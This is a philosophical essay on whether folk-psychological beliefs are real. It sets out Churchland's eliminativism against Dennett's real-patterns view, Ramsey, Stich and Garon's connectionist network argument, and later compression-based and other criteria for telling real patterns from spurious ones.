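Rorty's argument that science might do away with some mental states covered only sensations. The Canadian philosopher Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, extended it to beliefs and desires. He expected neuroscience to replace them, much as chemistry replaced the spirits of the alchemists. Yet he agreed with Dennett about so much that their disagreement is hard to find.

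### Laws of hope and fear

Churchland started from the premise that folk psychology is an empirical theory. We explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires, and he thought that explanations need laws, at least rough ones. The laws of folk psychology are so familiar that hardly anyone states them. For example, if a woman fears that something will happen, she wants it not to happen. If she hopes that something is true and discovers that it is, she is pleased.

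These laws have the same form as those of physics. A body with mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m, whatever numbers m and f are. Similarly, someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, will believe q unless she is confused or distracted, whatever propositions p and q are. Folk psychology relies on logical relations between propositions, just as physics relies on arithmetical relations between numbers.

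But theories can be false, even when they seem obvious. People once thought they could see the sphere of the stars turning above them every night. Churchland thought that someone who is certain from introspection that she has beliefs might be making the same kind of mistake.

Churchland pointed out that folk psychology leaves a great deal unexplained, including mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, the function of sleep, perceptual illusions, and how memory finds the right item so quickly. It also doesn't explain how people catch a fly ball on the run, hit a moving car with a snowball, or see in three dimensions from flat retinal images. He thought learning was an especially bad gap. Folk psychology treats learning as acquiring and storing beliefs, but babies have to learn how to do that too, and they can't learn it by storing beliefs.

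Folk psychology has also made very little progress. People used to explain the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy. Over two or three thousand years they have stopped doing this, and they now apply folk psychology literally only to people and the higher animals. Churchland thought that even there we explain behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did.

Churchland considered folk psychology's poor fit with the rest of science its worst problem. He argued that physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience increasingly form a single account of human beings, in which beliefs have no part. He admitted that a successful reduction was still possible, but folk psychology's record made him doubt that its categories would match those of neuroscience. He concluded only that folk psychology was a serious candidate for elimination.

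Some of these complaints are weaker than they look. We don't use beliefs to explain sleep, just as we don't use a road map to learn about the rocks under the road. The fact that people stopped attributing mental states to the wind and the moon may even count in folk psychology's favour. Attributing anger to the wind never helped anyone forecast it, whereas attributing intentions to a friend helps us predict where she will be. If people were following real patterns, we should expect them to give up only the useless attributions, as they did. Terence Horgan and James Woodward addressed the complaint about fit with other sciences, replying that Churchland demanded too close a match between folk psychology and lower-level theories.

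Dennett (1991), in *Two Contrasts*, doubted that folk psychology was a theory. He called it a craft, and said that the theory of folk psychology is only "the ideology about the craft". He compared the craft to our skill at anticipating how liquids will behave. A waiter can carry a full bowl of soup across a room even if his ideas about liquids are false or he has none. Similarly, neuroscientists might refute everything people say about the nature of belief without making anyone worse at predicting what others will do.

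That would protect the practice, but not necessarily beliefs. Churchland thought the alchemists, too, had a useful craft with a false theory attached.

### How to save alchemy

Many philosophers in 1981 thought neuroscience could not replace beliefs because beliefs were functional states. We define a functional state by its typical causes and effects, rather than by what it is made of. A mousetrap can be made of wood or steel, and on this view a belief could likewise exist in many kinds of machinery.

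Churchland replied with a parody in which a clever alchemist defends his theory against the new chemistry of Lavoisier and Dalton. Alchemists attributed the behaviour of substances to four spirits, called mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac. The spirit of mercury, for example, was supposed to make metals shiny and easy to melt. Churchland's alchemist says that being "ensouled by mercury" is really a functional state. A thing is in that state if it reflects light, liquefies when heated and unites with other things in the same state. He argues that discoveries about atoms can't refute this, because something is gold because of how it behaves, not because of the particles inside it. By this standard alchemists could make gold, though it was slightly inferior to natural gold.

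Churchland thought that people could defend any false theory in this way, including phlogiston theory, and that functionalists were doing it for folk psychology. He also criticised Dennett for holding that folk psychology is safe because it describes how a rational person ought to think. Churchland replied that the gas law depends on arithmetic but isn't a standard for how gases ought to behave. He argued that we regard the laws of folk psychology as standards only because we happen to value most of the behaviour they describe. One exception is the law that people are shattered when they lose what they want with all their heart, since nobody values that behaviour.

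Dennett's criterion for real patterns handles alchemy rather well, although the parody seems especially dangerous for him because he requires even less of the underlying machinery than functionalists do. Shininess and meltability tend to go together, so the alchemists had noticed a real pattern. Chemists kept that pattern, and still call such substances metals, but they rejected the claim that a spirit was responsible for it.

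Churchland could say that he expects exactly this to happen to folk psychology. On his view, there is a pattern in what people do, but no beliefs are responsible for it. The parody therefore leaves open whether "belief" is more like "metal" or more like "spirit of mercury". Dennett thinks "belief" names something in the pattern, and Churchland thinks it names a supposed hidden cause.

### Can anyone believe that there are no beliefs?

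A popular objection is that eliminative materialism refutes itself. When somebody says that there are no beliefs, her words mean something only if they express a belief and an intention to communicate it. But if she is right, she has no beliefs or intentions, so her words are meaningless and can't be true.

Churchland answered that this objection assumes a theory of meaning that depends on folk psychology, so an eliminativist will reject that theory too. He borrowed a comparison from his wife, the philosopher Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that living things differed from dead ones by containing a vital spirit. They could have argued that anyone who denied this refuted himself, because if he were right, he would have no vital spirit, so he would be dead and his statement would be meaningless.

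This is a good reply to the charge of contradiction. Eliminativists still need to explain in other terms how an assertion differs from a cough. But the first people to deny the vital spirit couldn't explain what made things alive either, and biologists explained that later.

### The shadow of a solid

Churchland's positive account of belief reports is close to Dennett's. In his 1979 book, Churchland suggested that such reports are indirect measurements. Dennett says that he took up the idea himself in 1982 and that Davidson later gave it guarded approval. A thermometer reading sums up the motion of some 10²⁷ air molecules in a room as a single number. "She believes that the train is late" similarly sums up a complicated condition, which Dennett described as "diffused in the behavioral dispositions of the brain (and body)".

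Churchland also compared speech to a shadow. He imagined a future theory that describes a person's state as a set of figurative solids in a space of four or five dimensions. In this theory, when the person speaks, the language areas of the brain turn one of these solids into a string of words, a "one-dimensional projection" of it. A tin can casts a round or rectangular shadow, depending on where the light is. Both shadows carry information about the can, but you couldn't work out its shape from either one alone.

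Elsewhere in the paper, Churchland gives an estimate that shows how much speech might leave out. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of the brain. Even if each carried only one bit per second, together they would carry at least 400,000 times as much information as spoken English, which he put at under 500 bits per second.

Churchland inferred from this account of speech that a system of propositional attitudes must fail to capture what is going on in a person's head. Dennett accepted the account but thought that beliefs are real as long as reports of them measure the underlying condition well enough to predict what people do.

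The comparison favours Dennett, because the can really does cast a round shadow when the light is above it. Similarly, rooms still have a temperature even though physicists discovered that temperature depends on the motion of molecules. To get from the claim that beliefs are projections to the claim that they don't exist, Churchland needs his further claim that folk psychology describes inner states with laws of their own, and that no such states exist.

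### A better bargain than beliefs

Dennett accepted that neuroscientists would eventually predict some of what folk psychologists have to treat as noise. He thought this was bound to be true in the limit, because a complete account of every neuron would leave out nothing that happens in the brain. But such an account would be a bit map, and as with the other choices between simple and accurate patterns, the extra accuracy may not be worth the added complexity. If the neuroscientific theory is hardly more compact than the bit map, he wrote, people will ignore eliminativists just as they ignore philosophers who tell them to stop believing in tables and chairs.

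The University of Hong Kong's *Dennett’s Response to Eliminativism* illustrates the point with a raccoon. To trap one, we assume that it is rational and try to outwit it, without knowing anything about its brain. In *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat in his Closet?*, Van der Burg and Eardley (2000) make the related complaint that Churchland gave no clear argument that people could ever use a completed neuroscience in everyday life.

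Churchland's imagined theory would lie somewhere between neurons and beliefs, since he did not suggest that we should predict one another neuron by neuron. He said that nobody could specify all the theory's solids exactly, just as astronomers can't take account of every body in the sky. People would use approximations, which would predict behaviour very well, at least in the short term. Dennett's Game of Life example has intermediate levels too, with gliders and the Turing machine between the cells and the chess player.

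Suppose such a theory correctly predicts a woman's actions 95 per cent of the time and folk psychology does so 90 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, an efficient record of the mistakes takes about 286 bits with the new theory and 469 with folk psychology. The new theory saves 183 bits, so it is the better choice if it isn't much harder to state or use.

But a theory's usefulness also depends on what we have to know before we can use it. With folk psychology, we can predict from one sentence on the telephone that a friend will be on the platform at 6.15. If the new theory requires a scan of her brain, hardly anyone will use it to meet a train, however easy the calculation is. To replace folk psychology in daily life, it would have to start from things that people can see and hear, or everyone would need new equipment.

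Churchland imagined several scenarios only to show that we can conceive of life without beliefs, and he admitted that they lacked substance. In one, people have implants that send signals directly from brain to brain, so they coordinate as smoothly as the two halves of one brain do. In another, scientists invent a language whose strings are neither true nor false, and everyone on the planet learns it within two generations. Nobody then has attitudes to propositions, because nobody uses sentences.

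Dennett agreed that a system more valuable than the intentional stance was possible, but invited anyone who wanted to bet on it to talk to him about the odds. His reply about the effort of prediction is therefore strong against a theory near the level of the bit map, but fairly weak against one halfway between that level and folk psychology. Folk psychology's long record doesn't help his case much, because its rivals so far have been things like astrology.

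The outcome of the bet would not prove Churchland right or wrong. When Brown found a more accurate pattern than bar code, Jones's pattern was still real. By the same standard, beliefs could remain real patterns even if Churchland won and everyone stopped talking about them. If he lost, folk psychology could still be false, since he said himself that old ways die hard and that people might keep using it after scientists had refuted it. The effort a theory takes to use helps predict whether people will keep talking about beliefs, but the dispute is about whether beliefs exist.

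Churchland returned to that dispute in *The ontological status of intentional states* (1988), a commentary on Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance*. Its subtitle, "Nailing folk psychology to its perch", seems to allude to the Monty Python sketch in which a shopkeeper nails a dead parrot to its perch to make it look alive. In his own commentary on the book, Stephen Stich reported Churchland's point that discredited theories have typically had considerable predictive power. Dennett therefore needed to add that beliefs belong to the pattern that makes folk psychology work, which he did three years later.

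### Sixteen facts about dogs, cats and fish

In 1981 Churchland could only guess what a theory without beliefs would look like. By the end of the decade, psychologists were building models of memory that contained nothing like sentences. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that if human memory works like some of these models, there are no beliefs, but they took no position on whether it does.

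Their argument is about a feature of folk psychology they called propositional modularity. We ordinarily take beliefs to be separate states that have meanings and effects, and that people can gain or lose one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice may have two good reasons for going to her office, to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. We assume there is a fact about whether she went for one of these reasons or for both.

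Ramsey and colleagues built a small network to show how a memory could lack this feature. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each hidden unit received a signal from every input unit through a connection whose strength is called a weight. It added the weighted signals to a number of its own, called a bias, and passed on a result that depended on the total. The output unit did the same with the signals from the four hidden units. The network had 73 adjustable numbers in all, 68 weights and five biases.

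The researchers coded each of sixteen sentences as a string of sixteen binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. Ten sentences were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have fleas". A standard learning procedure adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

No part of the trained network stores only the fact that dogs have fur. The code for that sentence has eight 1s, so 32 of the weights from the inputs carry a signal. Together with the biases and the weights leading to the output, 41 numbers help to produce the answer. The network uses 33 of the same numbers when it processes the question of whether dogs have paws. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used one particular belief and not another.

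They then trained a second network on the same sentences and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra fact. But the extra sentence may not have caused many of these differences, because the researchers trained the second network separately instead of teaching the new sentence to the first. Such training normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sixteen sentences would probably have differed in many places too.

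The choice of sentences also matters, because all sixteen answers follow from a single rule. A sentence is true if it pairs dogs or cats with a feature of furry animals (fur, paws, legs, fleas) or pairs fish with a feature of fish (scales, fins, gills), and false otherwise. The codes happen to make the two kinds of feature easy to tell apart, because each fish feature in the original sixteen sentences has exactly two 1s in its code and each of the others has at least four. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training, and both answers fit the rule. If it had learned something like this rule, it is not surprising that it had no separate place for the fact that dogs have fur, but where Henry left his car keys doesn't follow from any such rule.

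Ramsey and colleagues called their networks "tiny toys", and some critics, including Dennett, doubted that such networks could ever handle thousands of propositions. Far larger networks now answer questions on almost any subject, which weakens that doubt but doesn't show that human memory works in the same way. Other critics suggested that the network might store each fact separately in some hidden way, as a word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory and still delete it cleanly. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to the critics to make that discovery.

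### Whose beliefs are at risk?

If memory does work like this, Fodor's theory has a problem, because it needs a separate symbol for each belief that takes part in a person's thinking. Ramsey and colleagues credit Fodor with suggesting one version of the argument. They expected him to start from his certainty that there are beliefs and conclude that memory doesn't work like these networks.

The argument is much weaker against Dennett. Anyone who says that both networks "think" that dogs have fur can predict both of their answers without looking at the weights, because the networks share a pattern of answers despite their internal differences. Ramsey and colleagues considered the similar proposal that a belief is a lasting disposition of the network to respond in a certain way. They objected that these dispositions can't act separately, which folk psychology requires of beliefs, but Dennett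 can accept the objection and drop that requirement.

Dennett has to accept, though, that if Alice would have said and done exactly the same things whichever reason moved her, there is no fact about which one did. That seems tolerable when the question is why she went to the office. It is less comfortable when an employer had both a good reason and a bad one for dismissing somebody, and a court wants to know which he acted on. Usually there will be other evidence, such as how he treated other employees, but there may not always be.

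Stich argued in 1988 that connectionist models would help Dennett against Fodor but then undermine Dennett's own position. Fodor's best argument had been that nobody had an alternative to symbols, and connectionism supplied one. But Stich saw only three possible outcomes. If the best models turned out to use symbols, or if models with symbols reduced smoothly to connectionist ones, Fodor's realism would be right. If the best models contained nothing that matched beliefs, there would be no beliefs. Dennett had said that courts and ordinary people would still need the word "belief". Stich answered that the law also uses the phrase "acts of God", and that atheists can use it without coming to believe in God.

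Churchland's last outcome leads to eliminativism only if beliefs have to match something in the best model of how the brain works. Dennett looked for beliefs in a pattern of behaviour, and a connectionist model could explain them there without containing them. The comparison with acts of God is weak for the same reason. The pattern helps us predict what people will do, but calling a flood an act of God doesn't help anyone predict the next one.

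Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, defended beliefs without going as far as Dennett. She agreed with eliminativists that folk psychology is a theory about the inner causes of behaviour, but she thought the people who use it have no shared view about how those causes work. Children have the concept of belief by the age of six or seven, and nothing suggests that they have opinions about whether each belief has its own place in the brain. Almost any discovery about how the brain works would therefore be compatible with what they think.

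Egan also pointed out that even if a network stores a belief across many weights, this doesn't show that the belief has no effects of its own. She compared such a belief to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which causes the disease although, she thought, it probably corresponds to nothing significant in biochemistry. The example was a poor one, because biochemists had already traced the disease to a single change in one protein.

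Sound illustrates her point better. When a flute and a cello play together, the same air carries both notes, and no part of it carries only the flute's. Yet the flute's note may set a wine glass ringing while the cello's does not. But sound waves in air mostly just add together, which lets us separate their effects. The units in a network combine their inputs in more complicated ways, so their contributions may be harder to separate. Egan cites a very simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single fact even though the network stores it in a distributed way. So some networks of this general kind do allow beliefs to come and go one at a time.

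Egan treats beliefs as inner causes, so she can explain why a robot that Martians operate by remote control might have no beliefs, even if it behaved exactly like a person. Dennett can't explain this if he looks only at the robot. He would have to trace the signals and attribute the pattern to the Martians. That seems the right answer, but it requires him to care a little about where behaviour comes from.

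### Forty-five years later

By 2026, neuroscientists had produced nothing like Churchland's theory of solids, and psychologists, judges and everyone else still explained people's behavior by their beliefs. Most analytic philosophers reject eliminative materialism. Its few defenders are still answering the charge that it refutes itself, and newer charges of scientism. Many of those writing about real patterns have turned instead to the question of when a pattern counts as real.

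None of this refutes Churchland, who set no date for the replacement of folk psychology and thought it had already lasted 25 centuries without deserving to. He may also be partly right. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* argues that the evidence for language-like representations mostly concerns thoughts people can put into words. If so, much other thinking may be as unlike sentences as he supposed.

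Eliminativists might do better to argue case by case. If careful experiments showed that many more actions can be explained without beliefs, as ducking a brick can be explained by a reflex, folk psychology would gradually explain fewer things, as it did when people stopped using it to explain the wind and the moon. Each such case would also count against Dennett's claim that the intentional stance is the best way to predict that action. So far, though, nobody has found a way to predict that a friend will keep a promise to meet the 6.15 train without appealing to beliefs.

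## Does compression separate real patterns from spurious ones?

Dennett answered Fodor, Rorty and Churchland by pointing to a pattern in what people do. His answer depends on his criterion for calling a pattern real. If the criterion is too permissive, the patterns astrologers describe count as real too, and if it rests on arbitrary choices, so does the reality of beliefs. Philosophers have found problems of both kinds since 1991 and have proposed several repairs. In 2026 McAllister argued that no repair can work.

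### What no program can find out

A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No program can compute this length for every string, so we can't always apply Dennett's criterion in the obvious way, by comparing the data's Kolmogorov complexity with the length of the bit map.

Suppose someone had a program that could compute the complexity of any string, and it was 10,000 bits long. She could add a few instructions to go through all strings, starting with the shortest, and print the first one with a complexity of over a million bits. The whole program might be 11,000 bits long. But it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. That is impossible, so no program can compute the complexity of every string.

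People can still set an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. For example, a 500-bit program that prints a frame of 900 dots shows that the frame contains a pattern. Showing that data contain no pattern is much harder, because there may be a shorter description that nobody has thought of yet. Running every shorter program doesn't settle the matter, because some programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which.

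This is less of a problem for Dennett than it may seem, because his criterion doesn't require anyone to find the shorter description and was never meant as a method of detection. To defend beliefs, he only needs someone to produce a description that works, which is easier than proving that none exists. An astrologer can always say that the stars contain an undiscovered pattern, and no computation will refute her, but she has given no reason to believe it.

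### A language made for one frame

The choice of programming language causes more trouble. Suppose the noise in frame F is genuinely random. Someone could still design a language in which the program "0" prints exactly that frame and every other program is an ordinary one with a 1 in front. Descriptions of everything else become one bit longer, but frame F now has a one-bit description, so it contains a pattern by Dennett's criterion.

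Mathematicians have shown that such tricks have a limited effect. A computer that uses one language can run programs written in another if it first reads a translator, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages never differ by more than the length of a translator, which stays the same however long the data are. Suñé and Martínez rely on this result when they call Kolmogorov complexity objective. But even a translator of 125 characters takes 1,000 bits, which is more than a whole frame. Bar code saves at most 827 bits in any of Dennett's noisy frames (frame D), so for data this small the choice of language can make a bigger difference than the entire saving.

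One remedy is to require a simple language. Suñé and Martínez cite Stephen Petersen, who concluded that the bias is negligible if the machine that runs the language is small enough. The rigged language fails this test because its machine must have all 900 dots of frame F built in.

Another option is to collect more data. Even at frame E's level of noise, describing the dots as bar code would save enough bits to offset a 10,000-bit translator after about 118,000 dots. We watch one another for a lifetime, so the choice of language probably doesn't decide whether there is a pattern in what people do, though it could still decide a close case like frame E.

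The number of bits saved is also a poor measure of how much structure the data have. *Local Compositional Complexity* (Mahon, 2025) proposes a measure that gives high scores to speech, writing, drawings and photographs, and low scores to random or nearly uniform data. A completely black frame would score low, even though it compresses extremely well.

### Reading "boat" before the "b"

John Haugeland, who had also criticised the chess computer example, raised a more basic objection in "Pattern and Being" (1993). He thought that Dennett used "pattern" in two senses. In the first, a pattern is an orderly arrangement of existing elements, such as dots, and its order doesn't depend on who is looking. In the second, a pattern is something that somebody can recognise, such as a face. Dennett uses the first sense when he counts bits and the second when he discusses observers.

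Dennett replied in *Back from the Drawing Board* that he thought he had united the two senses through the mathematical definition of randomness, though he granted that he should have spelled this out. Any pattern that someone seems to see in a random sequence is an illusion, whereas some possible observer could recognise the pattern in a non-random one, even if that observer has to be "the whole universe considered as a potential observer". By recognition he meant only reacting differently to different things, and he wished he had chosen a more modest word.

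This link to observers is as loose as the one in *Real Patterns*, so Dennett in effect continued to treat patterns as arrangements but dropped recognition from his account of them.

Haugeland also pointed out, and Dennett agreed, that we often recognise a thing without first recognising its parts. Someone may read a distant word as "boat" from its context, and only then be able to see that the first letter is a "b". A person could even learn to recognise the word without knowing any letters. But Dennett denied that this was a problem for his view, because the difference between "boat" and "coat" still lies in their first letters. He wrote that patterns are patterns of elements "even if you don't know what those elements are (yet)".

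That works for words because we know the letters. We can also recognise that a friend is annoyed, but nobody has settled which elements make up that pattern. They might be movements of her face or the firing of her neurons. Until we choose the elements, we can't count how many bits we save by calling her annoyed. In practice, we judge such descriptions by how well they predict what she does next.

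### Worlds, phonons and usefulness

Under the principle Wallace named "Dennett's criterion", a large-scale object is a pattern, and whether it exists "as a real thing" depends on how useful the theories that include it are, above all for explanation and prediction. The criterion doesn't involve counting bits.

Wallace needed the principle for quantum mechanics. On the Everett or "many-worlds" interpretation, a measurement that could have several results has all of them, each in its own branch of the universe. These branches are not among the basic theory's ingredients. Wallace argued that they are patterns in the evolving quantum state, and that physicists already accept such patterns elsewhere. For example, physicists describe the vibrations of a crystal as a gas of particles called phonons. Phonons are patterns in the movements of the crystal's atoms, but physicists talk about them as confidently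 as about the atoms.

Judging patterns by their usefulness resolves some of the awkward cases. The rigged language doesn't make frame F any easier to explain or predict. There is also a stronger case for the glider in the Game of Life, because talking about gliders saves a great deal of calculation even when it saves hardly any bits.

But Wallace doubts his own principle, starting with what the word "real" adds. It can't mean that the pattern exists, because we can sort patterns into real ones and mere ones only if both kinds exist. Nor can it mean that scientists do well to treat the pattern as real, since a scientist who uses phonons and calls them real does nothing different in practice from one who uses them and doesn't. If the principle is only about when it is useful to talk as if there were such a thing, it is a form of instrumentalism, which is uncomfortable because solid matter is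 a pattern too. If it is a truth about what exists, it is unclear how anyone could know it, or how two philosophers could settle a disagreement about which kind of usefulness counts.

Wallace answers by looking at the mathematics first. Physicists can derive the equations for a fluid from those for its molecules, given some further assumptions. Convenience plays no part in that derivation and matters only afterwards, when we choose how to describe the result in ordinary language, as an object with parts and properties.

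This is a good answer for water, but it doesn't yet help with beliefs, because nobody has derived folk psychology from neuroscience and Wallace's suggestions about the other sciences are tentative.

### Banning idle patterns

Ladyman and his co-author Don Ross wanted something less dependent on what people find useful. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), they tried to avoid two consequences that Dennett seemed willing to accept. One was an explosion in the number of real patterns. The other was that a pattern's reality might depend on how much noise an observer will tolerate, as it seems to when Jones and Brown bet on the same dots. Simplified, their definition makes three demands on a real pattern:

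- It is projectible, so that people can use it to calculate things about cases they haven't observed.
- It carries information about some data more economically than the bit map does.
- No more economical real pattern makes it redundant.

They measured economy by logical depth instead of program length. Logical depth is the number of steps a computer needs to produce the result from the shortest program.

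The last requirement is new. Someone who knows how the planets move doesn't need a separate pattern for how they move on Tuesdays. Ladyman and Ross wanted to list exactly the patterns needed to reconstruct the data in full.

Suñé and Martínez found that the definition, at least when they restated it in terms of program length, doesn't guarantee this. They imagined three random strings, A1, A2 and A3, of 200 megabytes each. Joined together they make a 600-megabyte string A, and the dataset is A written out twice. A is clearly a pattern in the data, and so is A1, since it occurs twice. Now suppose we attach 200 megabytes of irrelevant random digits to A1 to make a new string, Q. Q is useless to anyone who already has A1, but it carries information about the data because it contains A1. And no string shorter than Q is enough to reconstruct all the data, because that takes about 600 megabytes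 and Q has only 400. So Q meets the definition, and we can make any number of such patterns by adding irrelevant digits to a real one.

Simply preferring shorter patterns would not help. The first half of A2 is shorter than A1 but contains different information, so neither can replace the other.

Suñé and Martínez solved this with conditional Kolmogorov complexity. K(D|P) is the length of the shortest program that prints the data D when it can also use the string P. They call Q dispensable if there is a shorter pattern P such that

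K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P),

which means that anyone who already has P gains nothing from having Q as well. A pattern is real if there is at least one dataset about which it carries information and for which it is not dispensable. The padded string fails, because A1 is shorter and does everything it does.

The definition also gives a sensible result for Jones and Brown. Brown's rule contains all the information in Jones's bar code, but it is longer, so it can't make bar code dispensable. Bar code can't make Brown's rule dispensable either, because Brown's rule contains extra information. Both patterns can therefore be real, regardless of anyone's view of noise.

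### Why not just separate signal from noise?

Mathematicians already had a method for dividing data into a meaningful part and an accidental part. The method describes a string by first specifying a set in which the string is a typical member, then giving its position in that set. For frame B, the set could be all the frames that differ from clean bar code in exactly 90 places. There are about 2⁴¹⁸ such frames, so the position takes about 418 bits, and the rest of the description is the rule for bar code. With the best set, the two parts together are about as short as any description of the string can be.

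Suñé and Martínez rejected this method as an account of patterns because it takes in all the regularities at once, whereas scientists usually study a few at a time. For example, geneticists study CpG islands, which are stretches of DNA where one particular pair of bases is unusually common, but you couldn't reconstruct the whole genome from the locations of these islands. Some patterns even include what the method would treat as noise. In about a tenth of the genome of the worm *C. elegans*, runs of the bases A and T recur roughly every ten bases. The interval may be ten rather than twenty partly by accident, but geneticists still need to know it.

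Their own definition has weaknesses too. Its ban on redundancy is lenient, since every long stretch of A counts as a separate real pattern. A contains all of these stretches, but it is longer than any of them, so it can't make them redundant.

A more serious problem concerns short rules. Suñé and Martínez measure the information that P carries about D by how far P shortens the best possible description of D. If D contains bar code, the best description already uses the rule, so being given the rule saves only the bits needed to state it, about 22 in the agreed format. By this measure, bar code carries at most about 22 bits of information about frame B, although it saves hundreds of bits compared with the bit map. More data won't raise the figure, and a change of language could easily alter description lengths by more than that. The definition suits long strings that recur, as in genetics,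 much better than brief generalisations like those of folk psychology.

Suñé and Martínez themselves raise another difficulty, which is that anyone can turn a random string into a real pattern by writing it out twice and calling the result a dataset. They reply that only bona fide data count, meaning data that come from the world through actual research. They leave open what makes data bona fide, though they consider this a central question for any theory like Dennett's.

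### The dead salmon

Dennett treated simple models as compressed versions of a system's detailed behaviour. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Tyler Millhouse questioned whether scientific models compress data. He argued that the practice of data scientists complicates Dennett's view and undermines the usual justification for treating the patterns in these models as real.

A doctor's model shows a possible problem. Suppose it predicts patients' blood pressure from their age and weight. Nobody could recover the patients' records from the model, because it doesn't contain their ages and weights, or how far each patient departs from the prediction. Adding these would give a complete description, but that isn't what doctors mean by the model. Folk psychology is similar. We predict from one sentence on the telephone that a friend will be on the platform, without trying to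 reproduce every detail of her walk there.

A defender of compression can answer that the model shortens the list of blood pressures for someone who already has the ages and weights. That seems right, but it changes the criterion, because a pattern would then be real relative to information we take as given.

Millhouse's other proposal is that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complicated the interpretation it needs. The Santa Fe Institute's *Really real patterns*, a summary of Millhouse's 2021 paper of that name, illustrates this with a dead salmon. Neuroscientists put the fish in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and their analysis seemed to reveal activity in its brain. Researchers have to interpret a scanner's measurements to produce a map of brain activity, and in doing so they can read in a pattern that isn't there.

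In a passage that Geometry Matters quotes, Millhouse explains that an interpretation is simple when the physical states it counts as the same really are alike and differ from those it counts as something else. A one-line rule is enough to interpret an electronic circuit as storing a 0 or a 1, since every voltage below a certain level counts as 0 and every voltage above it as 1. Interpreting a brick wall as playing chess would take a huge table that assigns a move to each arrangement of the wall's molecules, because the arrangements that stand for the same move have nothing in common. The chess would come entirely from the table, and the code book used to read a famous game into a pattern of flickering dots fails for the same reason.

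This improves on counting only the bits in the data, because it stops people from hiding a pattern in the interpretation. It still has the problem about languages, since the length of a table depends on how one writes it.

The salmon is an imperfect example because the error came from the number of places the researchers looked. They could run the same analysis on a living person, so its complexity wasn't the problem. If a scan divides a brain into 8,000 small volumes, and each has a one in a thousand chance of seeming active by accident, about eight will. A second scan would show the specks somewhere else, so they fail the test of projectibility.

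### More than one kind of evidence

Measuring the salmon's brain with a different method would be another way to show that the pattern is spurious. Ladyman thinks scientists generally check for something by more than one method before they accept that it exists. He distinguishes the familiar idea that a theory should have several independent lines of evidence from the further idea that a real object can be detected in more than one way.

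Atoms are his best case. Chemists and physicists worked out the number of atoms in a given amount of matter by entirely different methods, and the results agreed. The agreement persuaded the mathematician Henri Poincaré, one of the last holdouts. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain rocks and fossils, but came to accept them because of magnetic measurements from the ocean floor. Physicists recognised cosmic rays as charged particles when they found that the Earth's magnetic field affected the rays' intensity.

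Beliefs do fairly well on this test. The friend who believes that a train arrives at 6.15 tells people so, looks at her watch at 6.05 and is annoyed if someone delays her. She could easily have done one of these things without the others, so the fact that they fit together is some evidence that the belief is a real pattern. A horoscope does worse, because it appears in only one kind of data, the newspaper. Ladyman thinks people and social structures can pass the test on the same terms as molecules.

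But the test is too strict as a definition of reality. The bar code pattern in a printed frame shows up only in the dots, and gliders show up only in the cells, yet both are clear cases of patterns. Having only one kind of evidence for something is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that it isn't real.

### Any pattern, plus a remainder

McAllister rejects an assumption common to all these proposals, that only some patterns are real. His argument begins with scientists' practice of analysing data as the sum of a pattern and a remainder.

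Suppose an instrument gives the readings 3, 5, 7, 9 and 12. A scientist might see the pattern 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, with a remainder of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 that she calls noise. But the readings are equally the sum of 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the first digits of pi, and the remainder 0, 4, 3, 8, 7. Any pattern of five numbers will add up to the readings if we choose the right remainder. So every dataset exhibits every pattern of the right length, though some patterns come with much more noise than others.

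Scientists often take several patterns in the same data seriously, as oceanographers do with sea height. Botanists who measure photosynthesis in conifers find one pattern over a day, another over a few days and a third over the seasons, each with its own cause in the leaves.

Anyone who thinks that only some of the infinitely many patterns correspond to something in the world must explain how those patterns differ from the rest. McAllister thinks we should give up the distinction between real and bogus patterns if nothing in the data marks it, as Einstein gave up a distinction in physics. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that a magnet moving past a wire at rest in the ether was a different phenomenon from a wire moving past a magnet at rest in the ether. In 1905 Einstein noted that the measurements were the same in both cases and concluded that there was only one phenomenon.

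McAllister sets two conditions on a satisfactory mark of real patterns. It must not assume that we already know what the world contains, and it must not depend on our decisions. A rule that only patterns with less than 10 per cent noise are real would break the second condition, because we would be choosing the threshold. He thinks that Ladyman and Ross break both conditions. They appeal to what a "physically possible device" could compute, which relies on current physics. As he reads them, they also allow only one real pattern per dataset, without giving any reason to think the world is like that.

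McAllister objects that using prediction to identify real patterns ties reality to an arbitrary level of noise. Suppose a pattern fits this year's data with 20 per cent noise. We might call it projectible if it fits next year's data at least as well. A pattern that fails this test is still in next year's data, as every pattern is, but with more noise, say 35 per cent. McAllister also asks us to imagine a dataset of all the observations that scientists will ever make. It exhibits every pattern, each with a certain amount of noise, and which observations people happened to make first can't affect what exists.

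He argues against economy on the grounds that the same pattern may or may not give the shortest description, depending on what else is going on. Dennett's frames can illustrate this abstract argument. Suppose a printer produces bar code and random interference changes 10 per cent of the dots. Bar code then gives the shortest description, at about 422 bits plus the rule. A bogus pattern in which the top five rows are black and the bottom five white matches clean bar code at exactly 450 of the 900 dots, so it saves no bits.

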